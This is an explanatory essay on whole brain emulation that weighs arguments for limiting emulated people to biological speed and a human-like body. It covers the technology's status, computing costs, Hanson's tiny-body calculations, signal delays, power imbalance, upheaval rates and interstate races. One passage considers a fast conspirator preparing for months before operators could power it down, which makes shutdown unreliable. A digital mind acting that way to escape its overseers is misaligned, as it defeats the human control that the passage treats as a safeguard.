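# Limiting emulated people to biological speed and a body: the arguments, and their place in law and society

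## What is an emulated person, and what would the limits consist of?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for building a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. An emulated person is the person that a model of a human brain would be, and would remember, argue and make decisions as the original person did. Other terms for an emulated person are "upload", "em" and "digital person". Nobody has yet emulated a human being, but writers have discussed the prospect for more than thirty years, partly because an emulated person could do things that a biological person (a human being with a living brain and body) cannot, such as live many times faster, do without a body, or exist in several copies at once. Some writers hold that a society containing both kinds of people would have to forbid such advantages or offset them. One way would be to limit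 every emulated person to the speed of a living brain and to one human-like body.

### From a brain to a running model

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of emulating a brain into recording, mapping and modelling. Researchers record a living brain with electrodes or fluorescent indicators, which show which neurons fire and when. To map the brain after death, technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack of images, and people correct its mistakes.

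The resulting wiring diagram, or connectome, shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one drives another or how readily each one fires, so modellers adjust those unknown quantities until the model's activity matches the recordings. The simplest models treat each neuron as a running total. Incoming signals raise or lower the total, it leaks away over time, and when it crosses a threshold the neuron fires and the total resets. More elaborate models split each neuron into compartments and simulate the ion channels in its membrane.

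This kind of mapping destroys the brain, so the original (the biological person whose brain was mapped) would not be alive to meet the emulation. A non-destructive method might change that.

Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that produces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make up a plausible answer. An emulation would contain whatever trace the memory had left in the brain, so it would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

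Builders of trained AI systems choose a general architecture, feed it data and adjust its internal numbers until the outputs are good enough, without copying any particular brain. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared emulation to "porting" software, which means moving a program to a new machine without rewriting it. A programmer who understands the language a program was written in can port it without understanding the program itself. Likewise, an engineer with good models of single brain cells could in principle emulate a brain while knowing very little about how the whole brain thinks.

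Roger Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading* (2023), draws the line differently. He would count a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) as an upload if its makers trained it first on people in general and then on one individual, and if it imitated that individual accurately enough. The difference may not matter much for rules about speed and bodies, since either kind of model would run on a computer, but it matters a good deal for the claim that the model is a continuation of somebody. Stanford plans to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on data that scientists will collect over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). However, training on brain data does not by itself produce an emulation of any one person.

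### Would anybody be in there?

Whether an emulated person would feel anything is a separate question from how they would behave and why, and Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their survey. The working assumption here is that a faithful emulation would be conscious. The usual argument is that consciousness depends on how the parts of a brain affect one another, which a faithful emulation preserves. Hanson relied on a weaker claim, that an emulation must act as if it feels because it acts like the original brain, and that many people will therefore believe it does feel.

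The best-known dissenter is the philosopher John Searle, who pointed out in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. He argued that the brain's particular biology produces consciousness and that a simulation of that biology on a chip does not. Defenders of emulation reply that simulating some things does reproduce them, and that a simulated calculation, for example, is still a calculation. The two sides disagree about whether consciousness is more like rain or arithmetic, and no experiment has settled it. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory also implies that an emulation on a conventional digital computer would not be conscious, because, on this theory, consciousness depends on the physical causal structure of the hardware, and such a computer has the wrong structure whatever program it runs.

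If the dissenters are right that an emulation would have no experiences, speed limits and body requirements would wrong no one. The worry about what fast, copyable agents could do to everyone else would remain, because it depends only on how they behave.

### Speed, saved states, copies and bodies

A computer works through a brain model in small steps. Each step might carry the model forward by a tenth of a millisecond, and nothing in the model fixes how long the machine takes over it. So an emulated person has two kinds of time. Clock time is time as the outside world measures it; subjective time is time as the emulated person lives it. The speed ratio is the second divided by the first:

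speed ratio = subjective time ÷ clock time

A ratio of 1 is biological speed. At 1,000, a person lives a thousand years per calendar year, or nearly six weeks per hour. Ratios below 1 are also possible, and at zero the person is paused.

A saved state is a complete record of the model at one moment, stored but not running. If an accident destroys the hardware, the operators can load the latest saved state into a new machine, and the person carries on with no memory of anything since the save. If they load it while the first instance is still running, they create a copy, which is a further running instance from the same scan or a later saved state. Hanson described the two minds as identical at the moment of copying and said they diverge as their experiences differ.

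Hanson expected that an emulation with no connection to the world would go mad or attempt suicide, though even crude fingers and eyes or ears might be enough for a working life spent on novels or mathematics. An emulated person might have an android body, a virtual body in a simulated world, or a physical body that its computer operates from elsewhere. Physical bodies need not be human-sized; Hanson worked out one about seven millimetres tall.

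### Four rules that are easy to confuse

A demand that emulated people live "on a human scale" could mean any of four rules. The table lists each rule and some of what it would permit if a society adopted only that rule.

| Rule | What it forbids | What it permits on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Running above a set speed ratio, here usually 1 | Living without a body, making a thousand copies, redesigning one's memory |
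| Body requirement | Living without a human-like body, or through several; the body must be physical in the strict form and may be virtual in the loose form | Thinking a thousand times faster than one's body moves; making copies, each with its own body |
| Limit on copies | Running more than a set number of instances of one person | Running fast, without a body and with new abilities |
| Ban on enhancement | Altering the model to give it abilities beyond the human range | Running an unaltered human mind fast, without a body and in many copies |

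A legislature could therefore adopt any one of these limits without the others. Drafters would also need to define exactly what each limit covers.

A speed limit, as defined here, sets a maximum speed but no minimum, so an emulated person could slow down, or pause for a century, without breaking it. It also applies to each running instance separately, so it doesn't limit how much one person's copies can live and work in total.

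The strict body requirement has to settle whether an emulated person who runs in a data centre and controls a robot across town has one human-like body or is a computer using a tool. A physical body of ordinary size limits how fast the person can move, but they could still think at any speed between movements. A virtual body need not limit either, because programmers can speed up the virtual world along with the person in it.

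Saved states are a difficult case for a limit on copies. A saved state experiences no subjective time, and Dearnaley suggests that backing oneself up may be the most harmless of the digital advantages, one that a society might allow even if it banned the others. The limit could reasonably cover only running copies.

A ban on enhancement must distinguish alteration from ordinary learning, because a faithful emulation would have to learn, and learning would change its connections. In the early years there might be little enhancement to forbid, because if engineers port a brain without understanding its organisation, as Hanson supposed, they will not know how to improve it much.

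Merging fits none of the four neatly. Suppose ten copies each live one year at a ratio of 1 and then combine into a single person who remembers all ten years. That person has gained ten years of memories in one calendar year, though no copy broke the speed limit. Dearnaley thinks it almost certain that copies with small differences could effectively merge. Hanson placed merging late in the technology's development, after people had learned enough about the brain's high-level organisation to modify it substantially. Neither describes a method, but Hanson's caution looks better founded, because two brains that have learned different things no longer match connection by connection.

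### Where the idea comes from

This literature first treated speed and body size as questions of engineering and cost. Hanson's 1994 article cites Hanson's 1992 workshop paper on reversible computing for the point that larger, slower bodies could run much cooler. The article treats fast minds, small bodies and copies as things people would choose when profitable. Hanson foresaw that voters alarmed by competition for wages might ban uploading or restrict copying. Hanson argued against such bans because they would delay the change or drive it into hiding, and thought politicians would do better to tax uploads and copies and compensate the losers. The article proposes neither a speed limit nor a body requirement.

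Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation in 2008, when the concept was still largely theoretical. Zanichelli and colleagues take their distinction between simulation and emulation from that roadmap and measure the field's progress from 2008.

Dearnaley's 2023 essay explicitly calls for limits. Digital minds would have the advantages of being able to run faster, back themselves up, make copies, merge, communicate at higher bandwidth and improve themselves. Dearnaley argues that society must either forbid these things, perhaps with one or two harmless exceptions, or impose burdens and controls on those who do them, because people with very unequal powers cannot be trusted to treat one another well. The suggested controls include a loss of mental privacy, compulsory modification to make the person care more about others, and close supervision by a superintelligent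 AI that reliably serves human interests. At a minimum, Dearnaley would require a long list of rules and an AI legal system to enforce them.

Dearnaley's essay sets no speed ratio and does not require an uploaded person to have a body. A maximum speed ratio of 1 combined with one human-like body is an inference from the essay's general demand. It is one specific way to meet that demand, but Dearnaley does not propose it.

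### How far the technology has got

Brain mapping has advanced furthest. In September 2026 an international consortium published the complete connectome of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,700 neurons. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI helping to assemble the images, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). For humans, the largest comparable map in the 2025 survey covers about a cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Recording neural activity is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons individually and at the same time. The best figures were about 80 per cent of the brain in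 larval zebrafish and half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, mostly at rates too slow to catch individual firings. Nobody yet knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Hormones, glial cells and the chemicals that modulate whole circuits may all matter.

Working brain simulations are less advanced than brain maps. In March 2026 the chief executive of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, appeared to confirm on X that it had uploaded a fruit fly. The claim led Carboncopies, a brain-emulation non-profit, to call for agreed definitions and tests of success. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited system. About 140,000 simplified neurons, wired according to a real fly's connectome, send a handful of signals to body controllers that engineers had trained to imitate flies. Learning and hormonal changes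 are largely missing. Within weeks, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington had trained a system based on a worm's connectome to walk a virtual fly body, as described in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A walking virtual fly is therefore weak evidence that the fly's own wiring produces the behaviour. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 survey, conceded that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating a human brain is probably a few decades off. At a conference in November 2025, the institute's researchers and Japanese colleagues presented a model of a whole mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons, which they had run on the supercomputer Fugaku. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) called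 it a "virtual copy", but the team built it from databases of cell types and connections rather than from a particular mouse, and its connections do not change with experience. GeekWire reported that the machine needed up to 32 seconds to produce one second of brain activity, a speed ratio of about 1/32.

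## How fast could an emulated person run, and what body could keep up?

An emulated person's speed depends on the machine and on how well the program uses it. The mouse-cortex model on Fugaku ran at about 1/32 of biological speed, so a machine that finished each step 32 times sooner would have run it at biological speed. Some detailed simulations are even slower. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain-modelling methods, clusters with 120 processors take about six days to compute ten minutes of activity in one region of a rat's cortex, which is roughly 1/860 of biological speed.

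The computing needed to emulate a human brain depends on how much biological detail matters, which nobody knows. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the 2008 roadmap's range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. The American supercomputer El Capitan has reached about 1.7 × 10^18 on a standard benchmark. If the lowest estimate is right, it could in theory run a person at about 1,700 times biological speed. If the highest is right, one subjective second would take about 18,000 years. In either case, a brain model would probably run more slowly than that, because its processors would spend much of their time waiting for data. Processing power has tripled every two years, while the capacity of the links between chips has grown only 1.4-fold. Zanichelli and colleagues still think real-time human emulation may be feasible before long, at first on large clusters. The first emulated people may therefore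 run at or below biological speed, so limiting them to that speed would not affect them.

### What it would cost to run faster

In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of an economy of emulated workers, Hanson (2016) argues that the cost of running an emulated person is nearly proportional to speed, because a brain's neurons work in parallel. He expects this to hold from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed, and perhaps further. To double a person's speed, an operator can move half of each processor's neurons to a new processor. Each step then takes half as long on twice the hardware, so an hour of subjective time costs about the same at any speed in this range. Running one person for a year at 1,000 times human speed would cost about as much as running a thousand people for a year at human speed.

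The work cannot be divided among ever more processors, because at some point they mostly wait for one another's signals. Hanson uses the term "top cheap" speed for the highest speed at which cost still rises nearly in proportion to speed. The book's chapter *Scales* puts it at a million times human speed or more, based on how fast signals travel and circuits switch.

Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, between one million and 300 million times faster. If the machine is the size of a brain and signal delay limits its speed, the emulated person could run faster by the same factor.

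A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program needed 10,000 switching cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, it would finish in 15 billionths of a second, a little over a million times faster than the real neuron.

Both parts of the derivation are optimistic for any foreseeable machine. The 10,000 cycles are an assumption, since nobody has written the program. The signal calculation assumes a computer as small as a brain. In a machine 30 metres across, about 200 times the width of a brain, the lower figure would drop from a million to about 6,000. Hanson's estimate also requires energy and cooling to be cheap enough to make the fastest circuits worth using.

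*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from real hardware. It describes a simplified simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. Using four times as many of the machine's nodes made the simulation almost 3.8 times faster, which is nearly proportional. For a half-sized model, eight times the hardware gave only about a 5.7-fold speedup, because the nodes could no longer exchange signals while they computed. So cost does rise with speed, but so far this has been shown only over a small part of the range Hanson has in mind. An emulation would also be harder to spread across nodes than this model, which saves memory by regenerating its connections from a random-number formula. A particular person's connections would have to be stored, because the person's memories depend on them.

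Cost also stops being proportional to speed at very low speeds, but for a different reason. Katja Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that a person who runs half as fast needs half the computing power but just as much memory. Once memory is the larger part of the cost, slowing down further saves little. From Grace's figures for the brain, Hanson estimated that the slowest worthwhile speed would be between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. At that speed, the emulated person would experience a calendar century as about a third of a second.

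### A body small enough to keep up

A fast mind in an ordinary body would spend most of its time waiting for its limbs to move. In *Lillipution Uploads*, a post to an online nanotechnology group, Hanson (1992) proposed shrinking the body. He thought people would want to keep a familiar physical world and that there would still be plenty of physical work to do.

The calculation assumes that, for bodies made of similar materials, the time each movement takes is proportional to the body's size. Long and short limbs can move at roughly the same number of metres per second, so a limb a hundredth as long finishes its swing in a hundredth of the time. Hanson scaled down a six-foot person with a brain cavity of 1,500 cubic centimetres, and filled half the cavity with memory and half with processors. For these components he used the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler's designs for computers made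 of molecular moving parts, which nobody has built. Each processor would be 400 nanometres across, perform a billion instructions per second and use 90 billionths of a watt.

Three unknowns remain:

- *c* is the memory that the brain model needs, in units of 10^15 bits.
- *s* is the computing it needs to run at biological speed, in units of 10^15 instructions per second.
- *x* is how fast the processors run, as a multiple of their normal speed.

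The results follow from these.

| Quantity | Formula |
|---|---|
| Height of the body | c^(1/3) × 6.8 mm |
| Speed of movement, compared with ours | c^(−1/3) × 266 |
| Speed of the mind, compared with its own body | c^(4/3) × (x/s) × 2.4 |
| Speed of the mind, compared with ours (the speed ratio) | c × (x/s) × 640 |
| Heat from the processors | c × x² × 56 watts |

Memory sets the size of the skull, and height grows only with the cube root of volume, so even a large error in *c* changes the height modestly. Heat is much more sensitive because it rises with the square of *x*. A processor driven twice as fast performs twice as many operations and wastes about twice as much energy on each. A data centre operator could avoid this by adding processors, but a skull has no room for more.

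If *c* = *s* = 1 and the processors run at their normal speed, the body is 6.8 millimetres tall and moves 266 times faster than ours, and the mind runs 640 times faster than ours. The processors give off 56 watts. Hanson thought this was too hot for a body in air, and said it would "glow like Tinkerbell". The mind is also 2.4 times faster than the body needs. Slowing the processors to 42 per cent of normal speed matches the mind to the body and cuts the heat to about 10 watts. In general, when mind and body match, the processors give off about 9.7 × s² ÷ c^(5/3) watts.

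With *c* = 0.4 the body is about 5 millimetres tall and moves some 360 times faster than ours, so one of our days would feel like about a year to its owner. This body needs less memory but is no cooler. If *s* is still 1, its smaller skull holds fewer processors, which have to keep up with faster limbs. Each processor must therefore run at 1.4 times its normal speed, and the heat comes to about 45 watts. The table also includes two pairs of estimates that Hanson took from the roboticist Hans Moravec and an author named Schwartz.

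| Case | c | s | Height | Movement compared with ours | Heat when mind matches body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 1 | 1 | 6.8 mm | 266 times | 10 W |
| Less memory | 0.4 | 1 | 5 mm | 360 times | 45 W |
| Moravec | 0.1 | 0.01 | 3.2 mm | 570 times | 0.05 W |
| Schwartz | 100 | 1,000 | 32 mm | 57 times | 4,500 W |

The memory estimate changes a thousandfold between the last two rows, the height only tenfold, and the heat by a factor of about 100,000. In Moravec's case, the processors also run far below their normal speed. Hanson noted that this would require reversible software, which avoids erasing information but needs roughly ten times more computing. The table leaves out this extra computing.

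Hanson's 1994 article, which also uses *c* = *s* = 1, gives about 16 watts for a body about 7 millimetres tall, while the 1992 formulas give 10. The article does not show how he calculated this. Hanson may have counted only the roughly 260 million processors that the mind needs at full speed, instead of filling half the skull with slower ones, and assumed that each used 60 billionths of a watt instead of 90. These assumptions reproduce the figure, but this is a guess. The difference matters little compared with the uncertainty in *s*.

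Even 10 watts of heat would be hard to shed at this size. A human gives off about 100 watts through nearly two square metres of skin. The tiny body would have only about 25 square millimetres of surface, so each square millimetre would have to shed about seven thousand times as much heat as the same area of human skin. Hanson suggested in 1994 that such people might live underwater.

The rule that movements speed up in proportion as a body shrinks is also only approximate. It works best for movements driven by muscle and springy material, and worst for those that depend on gravity. A leg that swings like a pendulum speeds up only with the square root of the reduction in its length, so a leg 266 times shorter swings about 16 times faster. Hanson says that gravity would seem much weaker to a tiny upload. Falling its own height would take about ten subjective seconds. Living animals do not follow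 the rule closely either. The conservation group Save the Elephants reports a study which found that reflexes take about 17 times longer in the largest land mammals than in the smallest, although an elephant is around a hundred times longer than a shrew. An artificial body could have faster nerves, but its owner would still have to relearn how to walk.

### Full-sized, remote and virtual bodies

By the same rule, a body of ordinary height moves at ordinary speed. Stronger motors would help only a little, because moving a limb ten times faster along the same path takes about a hundred times the force and a thousand times the power. So a body of human size and strength limits useful physical action, such as carrying, building or nursing, to a ratio of about 1.

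A body slower than the mind does not slow thought. At a mind-to-body speed ratio of 1,000, a one-second reach for a cup would take almost 17 subjective minutes. The engineer Keith Henson wrote in a 2012 essay that even a modest speed-up would make moving feel like "wading through molasses". Hanson expects emulated people to be able to change speed, so a person could avoid this by dropping to a ratio of 1 while moving and returning to 1,000 to think about the next move. To an onlooker, they would seem to move with normal agility and never hesitate.

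If an emulated person operates a body remotely, the link delays every movement, and the delay feels longer the faster the emulation runs.

An emulated person with a virtual body can move faster than human speed, since the simulated world can run as fast as the person does. A mathematician could live and work at 1,000 times biological speed in a body that felt normal. Hanson observed, however, that virtual worlds used for real work have to reflect the things being worked on. A builder therefore couldn't work at that speed, at least not all day, because real concrete would take as long to set as it does now.

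### Waiting for people and waiting for signals

An emulated person talking to someone slower has to wait for answers, even in the same room. If a biological person takes one minute to reply, an emulated person running 1,000 times faster waits 1,000 subjective minutes, or almost 17 hours. The biological person has no such wait, and may hear within seconds an answer that took the emulated person an afternoon to compose.

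Distance adds a wait of its own. In a tenth of a subjective second, roughly the longest gap that still feels immediate, a person at a ratio of 1,000 gets through a ten-thousandth of a second of clock time. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, enough for a round trip to a point 15 kilometres away. Hanson uses the same figure as the greatest distance at which two people at this speed could meet comfortably in virtual reality. The distance shrinks in proportion as speed rises:

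greatest distance = 15,000 km ÷ speed ratio

| Speed ratio | A one-minute human reply takes | Greatest distance for a 0.1-second round trip | A signal to the far side of the Earth and back takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 minute | 15,000 km | 0.13 seconds |
| 266 | 4.4 hours | 56 km | 35 seconds |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 15 km | 2.2 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 years | 15 m | 37 hours |

These are lower limits, since light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, and equipment adds delays of its own.

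Henson calculated how signal delay would limit the size of a community. The essay survives in a mailing-list exchange, Resch (2024), in *Upload/Download*. Some of its delays are too long (it gives three days for the round trip to the far side of the Earth at a million-fold speed, about twice the true figure), but the main calculation is sound. Henson allowed two subjective seconds for a round trip, as in a slightly awkward telephone call. At a million-fold speed, everyone in the conversation must then be within 300 metres of each other. A single layer of brain-sized computers covering a sphere of that diameter, deep in the ocean for cooling, could hold about 28 million people. Each tenfold increase in speed would cut that number by a factor of a hundred.

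A fast person can make a wait feel shorter by slowing down or pausing until the reply comes, which takes little more than the memory that stores them. But they lose time with everyone who stayed fast. In the same exchange, Jason Resch imagined an emulated person at a million-fold speed who borrows a robot body to run about in the rain for a few minutes. Their family and friends who stayed fast would go years without seeing them.

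Waiting would also affect what speed people chose. In 1994 Hanson expected little demand for very fast workers at first, because their colleagues and most of the processes they managed would still run at human speed. Investments would also seem to grow slowly, since at 1,000 times human speed a return of 5 per cent per calendar year is about 0.005 per cent per subjective year. By 2016 Hanson was predicting that a mature economy would settle on a typical speed of about 1,000 times human speed. He also predicted that people would cluster at a few standard speeds, each about eight times the one below, and that these groups would become social classes. If someone one step slower spent a minute on a reply, the faster person would wait eight subjective minutes, which is tedious but workable. A biological person would be more than three steps below the typical worker.

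## Why might a society limit how fast emulated people run?

At 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson expects to become typical, an emulated person would live nearly three years for every day a biological neighbour lived, though the two would still share laws, markets and borders. Several writers besides Dearnaley have explained why this might go badly, but they propose other remedies, so a speed limit is an inference from their premises.

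### Unequal power

Applied to speed, Dearnaley's argument runs:

1. A faithful emulation of a person has that person's self-interest, along with an ordinary conscience.
2. Conscience and law restrain self-interested people only while nobody is vastly more capable than everybody else.
3. Someone who runs many times faster than other people is vastly more capable than they are.
4. So a society that includes emulated people must either stop them from running much faster than others or find new ways to restrain those who do.

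The claim about self-interest is hard to dispute, because it follows from what an emulation is. *3. Uploading* warns against assuming that emulated people will be safe for humans because they have human values, a mistake Dearnaley had seen on the online forum LessWrong. Someone can have human desires without caring about other people's. Stalin had human desires, and Russia's citizens suffered for it. People need locks and police because they don't reliably serve one another's interests.

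The claim about law and conscience is more open to doubt. Dearnaley restated it in February 2026, arguing that human moral intuitions do not suit a society in which some people are orders of magnitude more capable than others, because people are skilled at forming alliances with rough equals but are not devoted to one another's good. Besides the kinds of control in the 2023 essay, Dearnaley mentions keeping everyone's capabilities similar, which a speed limit would help to do.

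Historically, slaves and other nearly powerless people have often been the majority, as a commenter on the 2023 essay pointed out. The commenter was questioning whether humans have much of an instinct for fairness, but the same fact gives Dearnaley's claim some support, since it suggests that people with a great advantage in power commonly use it.

Dearnaley guesses that if people in a society had IQs differing by more than a factor of two or three, the cleverest would exploit the rest unless a well-aligned AI policed them all. That figure can't be applied to speed. IQ scores place people relative to an average of 100, so "twice the IQ" has no clear meaning. A person running three times as fast as their opponent also has three hours to prepare for each of the opponent's hours, but is no cleverer than before.

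Running faster gives the most power in work that one mind must do in sequence and that needs little from the physical world, such as trading, negotiating, breaking into computer systems and planning several moves ahead. It helps a builder little, because concrete takes just as long to set. A thousand researchers at ordinary speed can put in as many hours as one running 1,000 times faster, but they cannot follow a single line of thought for six weeks in the space of an hour.

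The best reply to Dearnaley is that rich, armed and clever people already live under the same law as everyone else. A billionaire can hire a thousand lawyers, and a general commands more force than any town could resist, yet courts sometimes convict both. This only requires the police, the courts and the public to be stronger together than the billionaire or the general. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a list of tentative proposals, suggests adapting particular rights for minds with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the political speech of billionaires and corporations. A legislature following that model would regulate how people use their speed without limiting the speed itself. A court might, for instance, measure deadlines in subjective time, so that a biological litigant had 30 days to prepare and an opponent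 running 1,000 times as fast had 43 minutes.

The comparison with billionaires, however, has two weaknesses. A billionaire's power depends on other people, who can refuse orders, resign or give evidence, whereas a fast person could do much of the work alone. A billionaire also thinks no faster than a prosecutor does. Another comment under Dearnaley's essay suggests that operators could power troublemakers down. This would work if the operators noticed the trouble in time and still controlled the machine, but a conspirator running at 1,000 times biological speed would have eleven months to prepare during an eight-hour night. Shutdown is therefore a reliable safeguard only if some law enforcement officers also run fast, and a society that can trust those officers has less need to slow everybody else down.

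Dearnaley's argument also gives emulated people, who would compete with one another, a reason to want limits. Somebody who had raised their intelligence tenfold would be helpless against a Stalin who had raised his a hundredfold. Dearnaley rejects the objection that virtual dictators would be content with virtual palaces, arguing that people also want security, admiration, comforts for their living relatives and the power to make others behave as they think right, and that dictators almost never retire. But this is a reason to limit only differences in speed, and emulated people could avoid those by all running at 1,000 times biological speed, which would leave only biological people at a disadvantage.

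### The pace of events

Bostrom and Shulman raise a problem that would remain even if every emulated person behaved well by present standards. Suppose that wars, revolutions and seizures of property happen as often per lived year as they have in the past, and that fast digital minds do most of the living. A biological person would then have to survive far more upheavals than anyone could expect to. The number is easy to work out:

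upheavals in a lifetime = calendar years of life × speed ratio ÷ subjective years between upheavals

If there is one upheaval per subjective century and emulated people run at 1,000 times biological speed, a life of 80 calendar years contains 80 × 1,000 ÷ 100 = 800 upheavals, or ten a year. The table gives the figures for other speeds, and a person's chance of surviving every upheaval if each one leaves 99 per cent of people alive.

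| Speed ratio | Upheavals in 80 calendar years | Chance of surviving them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 99% |
| 5 | 4 | 96% |
| 10 | 8 | 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 0.03% |

A person has an even chance of surviving 800 upheavals only if each one kills fewer than about 1 in 1,150 people. The table also shows that a limit of 10 times biological speed would remove most of the danger, so the argument does not specifically support a limit at biological speed.

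Whether upheavals would follow subjective time depends on what causes them. A seizure of property would follow it closely, because it takes little more than a decision and some changed entries in a register. Many biological people in Hanson's forecast live on investment income, so they would be exposed. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a guest article on Hanson's book, calls even this forecast too optimistic, because very capable emulated people should find a way to take that income. A revolution among fast people would also follow subjective time, with a century of politics fitting into about five weeks, because losing patience with a government, forming a faction and replacing the leaders are mostly thought and talk.

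Other causes of upheaval would not speed up with emulated people. Armies would still have to move, factories would still have to build weapons, and harvests would still fail at most once a year. Some past upheavals followed the death of a ruler, but an emulated ruler with saved states need not die within any particular span of time. A revolution inside a data centre might also leave biological people unaffected if the new government honoured the old one's debts.

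The frequency of upheavals might instead depend on economic growth. In the blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson suggests that an economy of emulated people might double every month or faster, and that a typical worker would fit a career of a century or more into each doubling. At one doubling a month, ten months would contain at least ten subjective centuries, and so at least ten upheavals if they occur once per subjective century. But the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so one upheaval per century means one per six or seven doublings. If upheavals depend on growth, those ten months would contain only one or two.

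Growth at that rate could not last for a human lifetime either. Ten years of monthly doubling would multiply the economy by about 10^36, so upheavals driven by growth would become rarer long before anyone had lived through 800. Physical bottlenecks would also slow growth, though perhaps not by much, since Hanson argues that industries that depend only moderately on physical processes can spend more to get round them. Biological people would therefore probably face fewer than 800 upheavals, but even 80 would leave them with worse than even odds.

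Biological people would also have less time to respond to each change. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) describes the "pacing problem", the tendency of governance to fall behind technology. Developers know more than regulators, pay better and lobby to keep arrangements that benefit them. Fast emulated people would make the pacing problem much worse. If a legislature debated a bill for a month, emulated people running 1,000 times faster than biological people would have 83 subjective years to find a way around it.

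Bostrom and Shulman list "orders of magnitude increases in subjective mental speed" among the benefits that uploaded humans might enjoy, and they do not propose limiting speed. Their remedy is extremely stable peace and economic protection, which they think AI could make possible. They describe "treaty bots", AI systems that permanently enforce a treaty or a constitution. Two states that distrust each other might build one together, but this would fail if either could hide a flaw the other could not find. Alternatively, the less skilled state could design the system and the more skilled one inspect it, provided the less skilled state could design one at all.

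To reduce upheavals at a speed ratio of 1,000 to 0.8 per lifetime, institutions would have to prevent upheaval for 100,000 subjective years at a stretch, about twenty times the length of recorded history. Institutions that nobody can overthrow may also be impossible to correct. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that the same technology could make tyranny permanent, and they advise against making too many permanent choices early. A temporary speed limit, kept while people work out which institutions deserve to be permanent, fits this advice rather well because a later legislature could raise it.

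### Attack and races between states

Analysts since Thucydides have treated uneven growth between states, and the shifts in power that follow, as a cause of war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this idea to AI, which could make states unsure of the balance of power and afraid that rivals will overtake them. The same reasoning is an argument for limiting how fast emulated people run. If one state's strategists and weapons designers ran 1,000 times faster than everyone else's, they could do centuries of work in a year, except where they had to wait for physical tests. Rival states that saw this coming would have reason to attack first, or to speed up their own people with little care for safety. All the states would be safer if they agreed on a limit and kept to it.

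Running fast would also make emulated people easier to attack, because fast people have to live close together to talk without noticeable delay. Scientific American points out that a few large bombs could destroy most of the population if it lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson predicts. A speed limit would remove one reason to crowd together.

Bostrom and Shulman note that massacring a human population destroys a country's production, whereas an attacker who hacks or replaces a digital population can keep the hardware and what it produces. This makes attack more tempting. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, likewise conclude that much depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between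 states if computing time is easy to steal. A speed limit would not help much against such theft, since whoever stole the computers would be unlikely to obey it.

Eckersley and Sandberg also think it would be safer, broadly speaking, for emulation to arrive sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Slow processors would limit the speed of emulated people without anyone having to enforce a rule. They tentatively favour working towards emulation with open scientific methods and open-source software, not capping its speed. But if gradual change makes early emulation safer, a legal limit that started low, rose each year and was eventually removed could provide some of the same safety after computers had become fast.

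A speed limit would improve security only if it bound every powerful state. If one country slowed its own emulated people and a rival did not, the shift in power would be larger. The security argument therefore supports a treaty that states can verify, but not a limit that one country adopts alone.

Fast advisers might also make some crises less dangerous. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves a president a few minutes to decide whether a warning is real. An adviser running at 1,000 times biological speed would experience that half hour as about three weeks in which to study the warning. Scientific American says that fast minds might solve problems such as global warming and nuclear weapons before they got out of hand, but calls the balance of risks "murky". Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, finds both risks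 and benefits in closely coordinated groups of copies, which could override human values or help to solve global coordination problems.

The adviser's three weeks would be useful only if a biological president could absorb the advice in the minutes left. A government might well decide it was safer to let the adviser make the decision, particularly if its rival had already done so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race would probably encourage states to automate nuclear decisions. Fast emulated advisers would create similar pressure.

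### Drifting apart

A fast person might also come to hold very different values from everyone else. Experience changes people's values, and a fast person could live through centuries while a biological neighbour lived through a few months. People who make laws together need some values in common, so a society that wants to keep both fast and biological people as citizens has a reason to keep their speeds close.

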